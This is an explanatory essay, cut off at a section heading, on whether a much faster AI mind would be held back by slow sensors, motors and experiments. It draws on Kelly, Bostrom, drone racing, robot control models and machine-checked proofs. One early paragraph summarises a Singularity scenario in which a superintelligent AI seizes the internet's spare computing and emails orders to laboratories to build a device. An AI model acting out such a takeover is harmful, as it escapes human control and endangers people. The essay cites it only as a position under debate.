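# Does a fast AI mind need fast sensors and experiments to be useful?

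## The objection and the terms it uses

Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world quickly often rely on its speed. The speed of a brain is limited by its neurons, but software can run on faster hardware, so a machine that thinks as well as a person might one day do the same thinking in a thousandth of the time. A common objection is that this would help much less than it seems to, because thinking is only part of getting anything done, and cameras, motors, cell cultures, crops and clinical trials would be no faster than before.

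Writers disagree about how much slow sensors and experiments would limit a fast AI mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that thinking alone can achieve a great deal, a view he dramatised in the short story "That Alien Message". Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argues that experiments set the pace of discovery however fast anyone thinks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the answer varies by task.

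### Kelly's argument

Kelly set out the objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He was arguing against a scenario popular among people who expected a "Singularity", a point at which self-improving machines make technical progress too fast to follow. In that scenario, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails orders to commercial laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers the parts of a tiny device that can build further technology. Kelly asked what would really happen the day after such an AI appeared, and answered "not much."

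Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem will solve it. His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature in the world, because it does not contain enough of the right data. Experiments have to supply the rest, and experiments on living things take what he calls calendar time, at least days and often months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own rate regardless of the observer. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. He also rejects simulation (computing what a model predicts instead of running the experiment) as a way around the delay. A model of a cell can run fast, but somebody has to check it against real cells, and that check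 is limited by the speed of the cells.

Kelly's argument is strong because it concedes so much. He expects machines to become smarter than people, speed up discovery, and ask questions that no human would ask. He denies only that a gain in thinking speed produces an equal gain in results. I think he overreaches when he claims that physicists without a collider would know "nothing new", since old measurements can hold results that nobody has noticed, but his argument barely depends on that claim. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a restatement from The Technium, he lists persistence and imagination alongside data as things that intelligence cannot replace.

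### A mind that runs 10,000 times faster

Kelly attached no figure to "fast", but the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he discusses speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists two other forms: collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together, and quality superintelligence, which can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all.

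*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence, a whole brain emulation, which is a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. An emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it fall towards the carpet over what felt like several hours.

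The 10,000 is the speed-up factor, or how many times faster than a human a mind does the same thinking. It also converts outside time into the time the fast mind experiences, so one second outside becomes two hours and 47 minutes. A cup that falls one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, which is an hour and a quarter for the emulation, less than Bostrom's "several hours". The same conversion lengthens the wait when the emulation needs a fact it does not have. If it needs the result of a cell culture that grows for 24 hours, it waits 27 years in its own time. The thesis written in an afternoon would therefore have to be in a field like philosophy or mathematics, because a thesis in cell biology would take at least as long as its cultures take to grow.

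Bostrom considered this. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he notes that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind, which might cope in part by being very small or living in virtual surroundings. In another passage, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he adds that millions of extra sensors could increase the flow of data into a machine. The extra sensors would bring in more facts per second, but they would not make cells divide any sooner.

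### Reacting and learning

The objection makes two independent claims. The first is that a fast mind needs fast senses and limbs to react to events, and the second is that it needs new experiments to learn.

A driver who sees a child step into the road already knows to brake, and no experiment would give her a better response. She is limited by latency, the delay between an event and the arrival of its signal or of the response to it. Light from the child reaches her eye almost at once, but the signal still has to travel to her brain, her foot has to reach the pedal, and the car has to stop. Even if she thought instantly, her nerves, muscles and brakes would still take time. So the claim about reacting is true in her case, though the claim about learning is false.

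The claim about learning can be true even when the claim about reacting is false. Suppose a gardener wants to know whether a new variety of tomato will fruit on his shaded balcony. He doesn't need quick reflexes, because he can check the plant once a week. But if nobody has grown that variety in shade, he has to wait until the end of summer to find out, however much he thinks about it in April.

A sensor's sampling rate is the number of measurements it takes each second. A dashboard camera that takes 30 pictures a second can register the child up to a thirtieth of a second late, however fast its computer is. Bandwidth is how much information a channel carries each second, regardless of delay. A parcel of hard drives in the post has high bandwidth but a latency of a day or more. Bostrom's millions of sensors would raise bandwidth, but the driver already has enough of it.

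The gardener can learn from existing data, observation or experiments. Existing data are the measurements, records and publications that people made before a given mind started work, such as seed catalogues, weather records and a neighbour's garden diary. Observation means recording what happens without changing it, as when he notes how the neighbour's tomatoes do over the summer. In an experiment, he changes something on purpose and measures the result, for instance by growing two pots of the same variety and shading one. The distinction between observation and experiment matters because the neighbour with the sunniest garden may also have the best soil, and watching her plants would not show him which one made the difference. If somebody already ran the two-pot trial ten years ago and published it, a fast reader can find the answer in a second without waiting for new plants to grow.

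Kelly's essay is almost entirely about learning. Even his remark that useful AIs "have to be embodied in the world" appears among sentences about prototypes, failures and experiments, though on its own it sounds like a claim about bodies and reflexes. The teacup example is instead about physical action. The emulation can think about the falling cup for more than an hour, but it will catch the cup only if it controls a hand that can reach it in under half a second.

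### The published reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), a long blog post replying to Kelly, divides his argument into two questions: how hard it is for a given mind to reach a given conclusion from given data, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

On data, the post argues that scientific breakthroughs might need less information than people assume. It cites historical cases in which people had everything they needed for an invention or discovery but did not make it for centuries. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the means to build a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old and became widespread around 1280, but centuries more passed before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. As an analogy, the post also cites a more recent vision study in which half of the people recognised Napoleon in a portrait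 of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of information.

The balloons and lenses are decent evidence that people underuse what they have, although an ancient balloonist would surely have needed some trial and error. The Napoleon image is weaker evidence than it looks, because the viewers already knew his face and the 168 bits only had to pick it out from the faces they remembered. The same few pixels would have taught them next to nothing about a stranger, and the ageing cell in Kelly's example is similarly unfamiliar.

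*Think Twice* lists four ways to get more from experiments: run them faster, run them more efficiently, run them in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. One robotic system that the post describes tests 1,536 compounds at once. Choosing better experiments is the strongest challenge to Kelly, because a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand. Kelly therefore underrates what better thinking can achieve with the same laboratory.

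The post gives no case that supports a ratio of a hundred to one, but the logic is sound. Calendar time limits each experiment, but a project's length also depends on how many experiments must run in sequence. A thousand month-long experiments in sequence take 83 years, and ten take ten months. Running all thousand in parallel takes one month, provided that none needs the result of another. Neither running fewer experiments nor running them in parallel shortens the month each one takes. *Think Twice* suggests that artificial chemical networks could imitate a cell's processes at a faster rate, but somebody would then have to check the imitation against the cell, which brings back Kelly's objection. The post's conclusion that a superintelligence's calendar "might be measured in microseconds rather than months" therefore goes well beyond its argument.

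The ten-for-a-thousand claim is also about better thinking rather than faster thinking. A speed superintelligence has, by definition, thoughts of human quality. It would choose better experiments only to the extent that long reflection improves the choice, though it would have 27 years to reflect between one day's culture and the next. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. It remains an open question how much decades of planning would improve an ordinary scientist's next experiment.

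The two sides are closer than they sound. *Think Twice* accepts that science needs experiments and that physical tests must verify models, and Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery. They disagree about how many experiments a given advance needs and how long each must take. When readers discussed *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong, one pointed out that a machine could combine far more existing data than people can, without new experiments. Another effectively defended Kelly's position, replying that the slowest parts will hold progress back as everything else accelerates, and that particle accelerators don't improve steadily as computer chips do.

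### How fast present AI systems are

No existing system comes near Bostrom's factor of 10,000 on any ordinary reading of "fast", though the answer depends on what one counts.

The easiest thing to count is text. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. In October 2026 the two highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which tracks the speed and ability of AI models, were Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, and they produced 83 and 97 tokens per second. At a cautious 0.4 words per token, 83 tokens per second comes to about 2,000 words a minute. (A common rule of thumb for English, three quarters of a word per token, would nearly double that.)

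People read, speak and type more slowly than a leading model writes. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute silently and 183 aloud. Ordinary speech is slower still, at a little over half the speed of silent reading, according to *A Lingering Question Addressed*. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded 168,000 volunteers typing, and Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* gives the usual range as 30 to 60 words a minute. A leading model therefore writes about eight times as fast as a person reads silently, eleven times as fast as a person reads aloud, and 33 to 66 times as fast as a person types.

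Some models are much quicker. Celeris-1 reached 1,663 tokens per second, but it has no intelligence score on the leaderboard. The next fastest, K2 Horizon 375B A23B, reached 681 tokens per second and had an intelligence score of 18, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Words per second are still a poor measure of thought, because current models write out long chains of working before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5 lets users set how much of this it does:

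| Effort setting | Intelligence score | Tokens per second | Seconds before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 80 | 5 |
| Medium | 48 | 79 | 13 |
| High | 52 | 80 | 31 |
| Extra high | 57 | 85 | 121 |
| Maximum | 58 | 97 | 644 |

The writing speed hardly changes from row to row, but the wait grows from five seconds to almost eleven minutes. During the longest wait, a person who already knew what to say could type most or all of a 500-token answer. But if the model writes its working at the same 97 tokens per second, it produces about 62,000 tokens in that time, which a typist would need most of a day to copy. A useful speed-up factor therefore has to compare how long a person and a machine take to do the same task at the same quality, and it will differ from task to task.

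One model can serve many users at once, and its owner can run thousands of copies. This multiplies the work done per hour without making any single line of thought faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Copies help most when a task splits into parts that do not depend on each other.

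The largest claims about machine speed usually come from clock rates. Bostrom compares components, noting that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while a microprocessor ticks about two billion times, a ratio of ten million. *Think Twice* cites the same two figures and then imagines a mind running at ten million times human speed, which does not follow from the speed of the components.

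*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses the A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, as its example. The A100 ticks about 1.4 billion times a second, but fetching a number from its nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation of a language model. The smallest one takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two of these multiplications, which must run one after another. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks, to produce one token, a fragment of a word. That is 50 tokens per second.

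Newer systems are faster than that estimate. Celeris-1 needs about 0.6 milliseconds per token, so the post's conclusion that models do not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense now looks too strong, at least for producing text. But at one billion ticks a second, each token still takes about 600,000 ticks.

Special hardware might narrow the gap. In the discussion under the post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that circuits with a separate multiplier for every connection in a 175-billion-connection model could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, a later Nvidia chip. Another participant called the idea speculative and objected that signals cannot cross that much silicon quickly enough. The idea's defender conceded that such speed would be of little use in a robot, because cameras cannot gather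 light for new pictures that quickly and machines cannot move that fast. He expected the physical world to limit research at far lower speed-ups.

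## Reacting to the physical world: how delays in sensing, thinking and acting add up

A driver who brakes for a child goes round a sense-think-act loop: she measures, decides and moves, the world changes, and she measures again. One turn of the loop takes

loop time = sensing + thinking + acting + the world's own response.

Sensing lasts from the event until usable data reach the mind, and thinking turns the data into a command. Acting lasts while the command travels to a muscle or motor and force builds up there. The world's response is the time the car then takes to slow down. Thinking k times faster divides the thinking time by k but leaves the other three times unchanged, so even infinitely fast thinking cannot make the loop shorter than their sum. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total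 time.

Suppose the driver is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. She takes a tenth of a second to see the child, half a second to decide and four tenths to move her foot to the pedal. She then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, and the car stops two seconds later, so the whole loop lasts three seconds. If she decided instantly, it would last two and a half, which is only a sixth less. But the car would stop after 21 metres instead of 28, so even the small time saving given by the formula could determine whether it hits the child.

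### The falling cup

Bostrom's emulation runs at 10,000 times human speed, so it has 75 subjective minutes to watch the teacup's 0.45-second fall. If it watches through an ordinary camera that takes 60 pictures a second, it gets 27 pictures during the fall, one every 2.8 subjective minutes. Suppose it also controls a robot arm that needs 0.3 seconds, or 50 subjective minutes, to get its hand under the cup. The arm has to start moving by 25 subjective minutes into the fall, when the cup has dropped about 11 centimetres.

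By then the emulation has about nine pictures. Suppose somebody's elbow knocked the cup sideways at an unknown speed, and each picture locates the cup to within about a millimetre. From the first two pictures, even the best possible estimate of where the cup will land is off by about four centimetres, because a small error in the measured speed grows throughout the fall. With nine pictures the error shrinks to about three millimetres. Thinking longer about the first two pictures could not achieve this, because the improvement comes from the information in the other seven. An ordinary computer can also do this calculation in far less time than the gap between two pictures, so the emulation has little use for its extra minutes.

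Before each picture arrives, the emulation could work out a grip for every way the cup might be turning, then choose the right one as soon as it sees the cup again. That brings the thinking delay close to zero. The emulation still has to wait for the picture, and the hand still takes 0.3 seconds.

A stronger arm would help, but the force required rises steeply as the movement gets faster. To cover half a metre in 0.3 seconds, starting and ending at rest, the hand has to accelerate at a little over twice the acceleration of gravity. Doing it in a tenth of the time takes a hundred times the acceleration, or about 230 times gravity, which would break most arms and the cup.

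### Faster sensors and faster motors

As a camera gets faster, it soon runs short of light for each reading. Anders Sandberg explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) that if a signal arrives with intensity I and a sensor reads it f times a second, each reading collects only I/f. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so when a reading collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by about the square root of N.

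Suppose each pixel of a camera that takes 60 pictures a second collects 10,000 photons per picture. The random variation is about 100 photons, or 1%. To show the emulation 60 pictures per second of its own time, the camera would have to take 600,000 pictures a second, and each pixel would collect an average of one photon per picture. It would collect none in more than a third of the pictures, so the emulation would see mostly noise. Adding 10,000 of these pictures together would restore the quality, but the camera would need a sixtieth of a second to take them, the same time as for one picture at the ordinary rate.

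That still leaves room for moderate gains. A camera taking 600 pictures a second would collect 1,000 photons per pixel, with a variation of about 3%, which is enough to follow a cup. To go further, Sandberg suggests a more intense signal or a sensor that responds to a broader range of it, so a bright lamp would help the emulation more than a faster processor.

Motors also limit how quickly a machine can react. In Sandberg's account, a command has to travel the length L of a machine and the result has to travel back, which takes 2L/v seconds at signal speed v. Many machines also respond more slowly the larger they are, which adds KL seconds, where K measures their sluggishness. The total delay is (2/v + K)L. (Sandberg states it in processor cycles and divides by the processor's frequency, but converting seconds to cycles requires multiplying by the frequency.) For an arm one metre long, a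 signal at the speed of light makes the round trip in about seven billionths of a second. Nearly all the delay therefore comes from the arm's sluggishness, and a faster processor completes more cycles during that delay without shortening it.

Adding sensors does not remove these delays either. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off is a diversity sweet spot*, derived a formula that keeps latency and bandwidth apart. Suppose a hand or cursor has to reach a target of width W that lies anywhere within a distance D on either side. Picking out the target takes log₂(2D/W) bits of information. If the loop has a delay of T and carries R bits a second, then in the worst case the reach takes at least

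T + log₂(2D/W) / R.

For a target 4 centimetres wide within 32 centimetres, the logarithm is 4 bits. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a rate of 10 bits a second, the reach takes at least 0.6 seconds. Doubling the rate cuts this to 0.4 seconds, but even an unlimited rate leaves the 0.2 seconds of delay. The millions of extra sensors that Bostrom imagined would at best raise the rate, R. Nakahira and colleagues tested the formula on four people, who steered a wheel towards a target on a screen while the equipment added delay, made the control coarser, or did both. The reaches were fastest with moderate delay and moderately coarse control, as the theory predicted, though the test was small.

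For some jobs, electronics became fast enough long ago. As Sandberg recounts, an airbag's control unit has to decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Dedicated electronics could do that by the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Deciding in a microsecond instead of 15 milliseconds would hardly protect anyone better, but a chip that can do a thousand times as much work in those 15 milliseconds can better tell a crash from a pothole. Electronics are also fast enough for Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shaking reaches them because a warning can travel faster than the seismic waves.

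### How fast a body can use its mind

Beyond a certain speed, faster reactions stop helping, and that speed depends on the size of the body. Anything that swings or springs has a natural period, the time it takes to go out and back when nothing is driving it. A rod 70 centimetres long, about the length of an arm, swings from one end with a period of 1.4 seconds. A rod the length of a finger takes about half a second. Muscles and motors can drive a limb faster than gravity swings it, but short, light parts still move more quickly than long, heavy ones.

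A mind gains little by reacting much faster than the shortest natural period of the body it controls, because the body barely moves between decisions. If faster thinking also requires more hardware and energy, each body has a sensible top speed for its mind, and that speed is higher for smaller bodies. A robot a hundredth the size of a person would swing its limbs with a tenth of the period, so it could benefit from a mind that reacted ten times as fast.

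The fastest reflex in mammals' legs shows what is left of the loop when there is almost no thinking. A receptor in the muscle senses a stretch, and a nerve carries the signal to the spinal cord. There the signal crosses a single synapse (a junction between nerve cells), which is about as little thinking as a nervous system can do, and another nerve carries it back to the muscle. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, added up the delays in this reflex.

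| Step of the reflex | Shrew, 5 g (milliseconds) | Elephant, 5,000 kg (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor senses the stretch | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nerves carry the signal there and back | 1 | 70 |
| Signal crosses the synapse | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Signal passes from nerve to muscle | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Muscle activates | 1 | 25 |
| Force builds to its peak | 6 | 95 |
| Total, from a curve fitted to all sizes | about 10 | about 180 |

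The synapse takes less than half a per cent of the elephant's 180 milliseconds. Muscle takes about 70% of the total in animals of every size. For a 70-kilogram person, the fitted curve gives a total delay of about 76 milliseconds. More and Donelan are least confident in their estimate of the time muscle takes to build up force, because they measure to peak force, and useful force may come sooner. They also had too few measurements to tell whether the three shortest delays change with body size, so they treated them as constant.

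Elephants also move slowly, which makes up for most of their extra delay. At the speed where an animal changes from a trot to a gallop, the reflex takes about 25% of the time a shrew's foot is on the ground and about 60% of the time an elephant's is. At a sprint, the reflex of an animal of around 200 kilograms, such as a large deer, takes nearly all the time its foot is on the ground. If the animal steps into a hole, it cannot correct that leg's movement before the foot lifts again.

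More and Donelan suggest several ways animals cope with delays. Elephants keep their top speed almost 90% below what the trend among smaller animals predicts. The springiness of muscles and the geometry of legs absorb some disturbances before any nerve responds. Nervous systems also predict, using a model of the body to work out from late and incomplete signals what the muscles should do next.

Prediction may only suit fairly large animals. A signal takes as long to travel along an elephant's leg nerves as it would to cross almost 100 synapses, but a shrew's signal reaches the spinal cord in about the time it takes to cross one. This means only the elephant's nervous system has time to compute a prediction before a signal from the foot arrives. A fast AI in a large robot would also have time, because millions of processor cycles would pass during each delay.

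Reaction times also fall within a narrow range in organisms other than mammals. In *How fast do mobile organisms respond to stimuli?*, Rospars and Meyer-Vernet (2021) collected the response times of 81 species, from bacteria to elephants. The heaviest weighed about 10²⁰ times as much as the lightest, yet 95% of the times fell between about 5 milliseconds and 0.31 seconds. The typical response took about 25 milliseconds, close to the interval at which a flickering light starts to look steady. That is about a third of the time an organism needs to move one body length at top speed.

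These figures are consistent with the idea that reactions need only keep up with senses and bodies, but they do not prove it. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet attribute the narrow range to physical and chemical constraints that all living things share. If they are right, animals may react no faster because their cells cannot, and we could infer little from these figures about how much a robot would gain from faster reactions.

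### Drone racing

In drone racing, people and machines can compete with nearly identical drones. A human pilot steers by remote control while watching video from the drone's camera through a headset, whereas an autonomous drone senses and computes on board. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced their autonomous system, Swift, against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second.

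Swift reacted faster than expert pilots, but its camera was slower. Its latency from sensing to action was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for the pilots. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers 80 centimetres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. Swift's camera took 30 pictures a second and the pilots' cameras took 120, so at the same speed Swift flew 67 centimetres between pictures and the pilots' drones flew 17. An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, helped Swift keep track of its position between pictures, whereas the pilots were not aboard and could not feel their drones move.

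Only part of the 180-millisecond difference is thinking time, because the pilots' figure also includes the time their nerves and hands take to respond. Reaction speed also explains only part of Swift's advantage. Swift took off 120 milliseconds earlier than the pilots on average, but it also flew tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because it had learned to plan over a longer stretch of track. Human pilots plan no more than about one gate ahead. Swift was not faster on every part of the track, and it lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

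*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology that won a championship organised by others in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drone used one camera and an inertial sensor, without the stereo camera that Swift carried or the external motion tracking that Swift's makers used to refine its training. It beat three human world champions in successive knockout heats. Its fastest run, two laps through 11 gates, took 16.56 seconds.

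The results list no finishing time for any of the three champions in those heats, or for the AI in the final, so staying in the air mattered as much as speed. Bahnam and colleagues also found that their faster controllers were less reliable. Their most reliable controller took about 23 seconds to fly the course and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights.

Steering the drone during the race took very little computation. A neural network with three layers of 64 artificial neurons sent commands to the motors 500 times a second, using roughly ten thousand multiplications per command. The hard work came earlier, during training. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the training ran in simulation because it took millions of tries (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*). A mind that thinks quickly could do more of this preparation before a race,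 but it would not need to think quickly during the race.

MonoRace is also decent evidence that better processing can make up for poor sensors. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* quotes Christophe De Wagter, another member of the team, as saying that they wanted to find out "how much intelligence we could extract from very limited resources". The system combined its view of the gates with a model of how the drone flies. It could cope even when half of its pictures were corrupted, because the drone's motion was regular enough for the model to fill the gaps.

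But at the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat an AI drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release about the event. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was four all when the AI drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, explained that a human pilot can regain control after a collision and their drone could not. Unfamiliar lighting could also interfere with its camera, and another drone's wake could disturb its sensors. Running the same computations faster would not have solved any of these problems, though better training might have.

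### Robots that see faster than they think

The small network in a racing drone can do only one thing. Robots that fold laundry or clear a table on request often use a vision-language-action model, a large AI model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Running this model is often the slowest electronic part of the loop.

Eric Jang, then at the robot maker 1X, gave a rough comparison in *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 blog post. He wrote that AI chat assistants react once or twice a second, whereas people decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second. On these figures, a chatbot controlling a body would be five to ten times too slow to move like a person.

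*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives measured delays for robot models. π0, which has three billion parameters (adjustable numbers), is meant to send 50 commands a second, one every 20 milliseconds. On a fast graphics card, the first stage of its computation alone takes 46 milliseconds. A larger model, OpenVLA, took 321 milliseconds even after engineers had optimised it for speed, long enough for a camera running at 60 pictures a second to deliver 19.

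Faster thinking would clearly help such a robot, up to a point. Suppose that the camera adds 17 milliseconds to OpenVLA's 321 and that passing on a command takes one 20-millisecond step. Leaving out the movement of the arm, the loop shortens as follows:

| Thinking speed-up | Thinking (milliseconds) | Loop (milliseconds) | Loop speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 321 | 358 | 1 |
| 10 times | 32 | 69 | 5.2 times |
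| 100 times | 3 | 40 | 8.9 times |
| 10,000 times | 0.03 | 37 | 9.7 times |

The first tenfold speed-up brings more than half of the possible gain. Increasing the speed-up from 100-fold to 10,000-fold saves another three milliseconds, which would be unnoticeable next to the time an arm takes to move.

Until the models get faster, engineers work around the delay. Most of these models output a "chunk" of future movements instead of a single command. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out one chunk, then stops while the model computes the next. A robot can pause like this while carrying a tray of laboratory samples but not while striking a match. If the model instead starts computing the next chunk before the current one ends, the two may not fit together. Black and colleagues describe a robot whose old chunk takes its arm over an obstacle while the new one takes it under, so switching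 between them causes a violent jerk.

Their remedy, real-time chunking, starts from the number of commands the robot will carry out while it waits for a new chunk. If computing a chunk takes δ seconds and the robot carries out one command every Δt seconds, the delay is d = δ/Δt steps, rounded down. OpenVLA's 321 milliseconds at 20 milliseconds per command would give d = 16. Since the robot will carry out the next d movements of the old chunk anyway, the method fixes them as the beginning of the new chunk, and the model fills in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The movements it fills in stay close to the old plan at first and can depart from it more freely later.

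With this method, a two-armed robot lit a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it made the same motion 20% faster than when it stopped between chunks. But the robot still reacts late. If somebody snatches the match away during the delay, the arm continues with the movements the method has fixed.

Newer work keeps the same basic approach. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls it "practically unattainable" to compute a chunk within a single control step, and notes that the delay matters more with larger models and higher control rates. *FutureRTC* (2026) addresses a mismatch that remains even when computation starts early, because the model plans from the scene as it was d steps before the new movements begin. The method therefore bases each new chunk on a predicted future, which is roughly how More and Donelan think large animals deal with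 slow nerves.

Other designers, as Black and colleagues describe, split the model into a large part that plans at a low rate and a small, quick part that produces the movements. Nakahira and colleagues point out that human eyes work in a similar way. A fast, crude reflex steadies the gaze when the head moves, and a slower, more accurate system follows moving objects. But in a robot, the quick part has to stay small, so it can do less by itself.

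### Share trading

Share trading avoids most of the slow physical steps. A trading program receives price changes and sends orders as data, so it does not have to wait for a camera or a robot arm. The remaining delays are computing time and signal travel time. Sandberg notes that a market can become winner-take-all when one trader reacts faster than the rest, and then even a tiny lead is worth paying for.

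Signals already travel close to their physical limit, the speed of light. By Sandberg's figures, they reach about 70% of that speed in optical fibre and nearly all of it as radio waves. Between two exchanges 1,000 kilometres apart, fibre takes about 4.8 milliseconds and radio about 3.3. Switching from fibre to radio saves a trader about 1.4 milliseconds, while cutting a program's running time from 1 millisecond to 0.1 saves 0.9. Either improvement can let the trader act before a rival, so shortening both sensing and thinking is useful.

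An airbag has a fixed deadline, but a trader has to act before the fastest rival does, and that deadline gets earlier each time somebody buys better equipment. Faster computing therefore stays valuable for longer in trading than in a car or a robot arm. It gets the fastest trader a better price, but doesn't necessarily give them a better estimate of what a company is worth.

### Planning between readings

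If the sensors stay the same, faster thinking helps most when the current mind is slower than its sensors, as in robots run by large models, or when a rival is racing toward the same goal. It can also help when the deadline is fixed and the available data are hard to interpret. A self-driving car that has a tenth of a second to judge a blurred shape can use a lot of computation in that time, and a better guess may save a life. Faster thinking would do little for the elephant's reflex, which involves almost no thinking.

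When a mind is already much faster than its sensors, it can only plan between readings, and how much planning helps depends on how predictable the world is. A falling cup follows a simple law, so a few good pictures are enough to predict the rest of its fall. A drone's motion is regular enough to predict when pictures are missing, until the drone clips a gate or flies into another drone's wake. The child in the road is harder still to predict, because she might run on, stop or turn back, and her position in the last picture doesn't determine which.

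A fast mind could prepare for all three. But if the child has three options at each reading, there are nine possible sequences after two readings and more than 59,000 after ten. A mind that runs 10,000 times faster can examine 10,000 times as many sequences, but this extends its plan by only about eight readings, which is less than a seventh of a second at 60 pictures a second. The real gain may be larger, because many sequences need the same response and a sensible planner would group them. It may be smaller in chaotic systems, where tiny measurement errors grow very quickly. Either way, the driver will not know which way the child has gone until the next picture arrives.

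## Work whose results come back at computer speed

A mathematician can find out whether a proof is correct by having a computer check the steps and, unlike the driver, does not have to wait for anything to move.

The objection that a fast mind must wait for slow experiments is weakest in mathematics and software, where the objects of study are symbols or programs. A proof checker or a test suite (a collection of small programs that run parts of a larger one and compare the results with what they should be) replaces the physical experiment and often returns a result within seconds. No physical process has to finish first, so faster computers can shorten every step of trying and checking an idea.

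The checks still take time, though. A one-minute test lasts almost a week for a mind working at 10,000 times human speed. But engineers can shorten the test by using faster chips or splitting it among many machines, which they cannot do with a cell culture.

### Machine-checked mathematics

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had produced ten new results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each one solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem, and Quartz (2026) reports that every problem had been open for at least ten years. One result concerns how densely spheres can fill a space with many dimensions.

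All ten proofs have a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step of a proof against fixed rules. Authors can write "sorry" where they have not yet proved a step, and Quartz reports that the files OpenAI released contain no such marks.

In OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then translated each one into Lean. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices for an earlier model. The programmer Simon Willison took this to be the price per problem, which would still be cheap. Willison (2026) also pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success, so the ten results are weak evidence of how often the method works.

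Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the assumptions written in the file. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the 249-page manuscript that accompanies the proofs. People also have to judge whether a result matters. OpenAI says that an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which it shared in May, has already inspired further work.

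When a proof has no formal version, people have to check it. In February, OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that establishing whether such proofs are correct is hard without expert review. If a model wrote proofs a thousand times faster, most of the extra proofs would have to wait for those experts.

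### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

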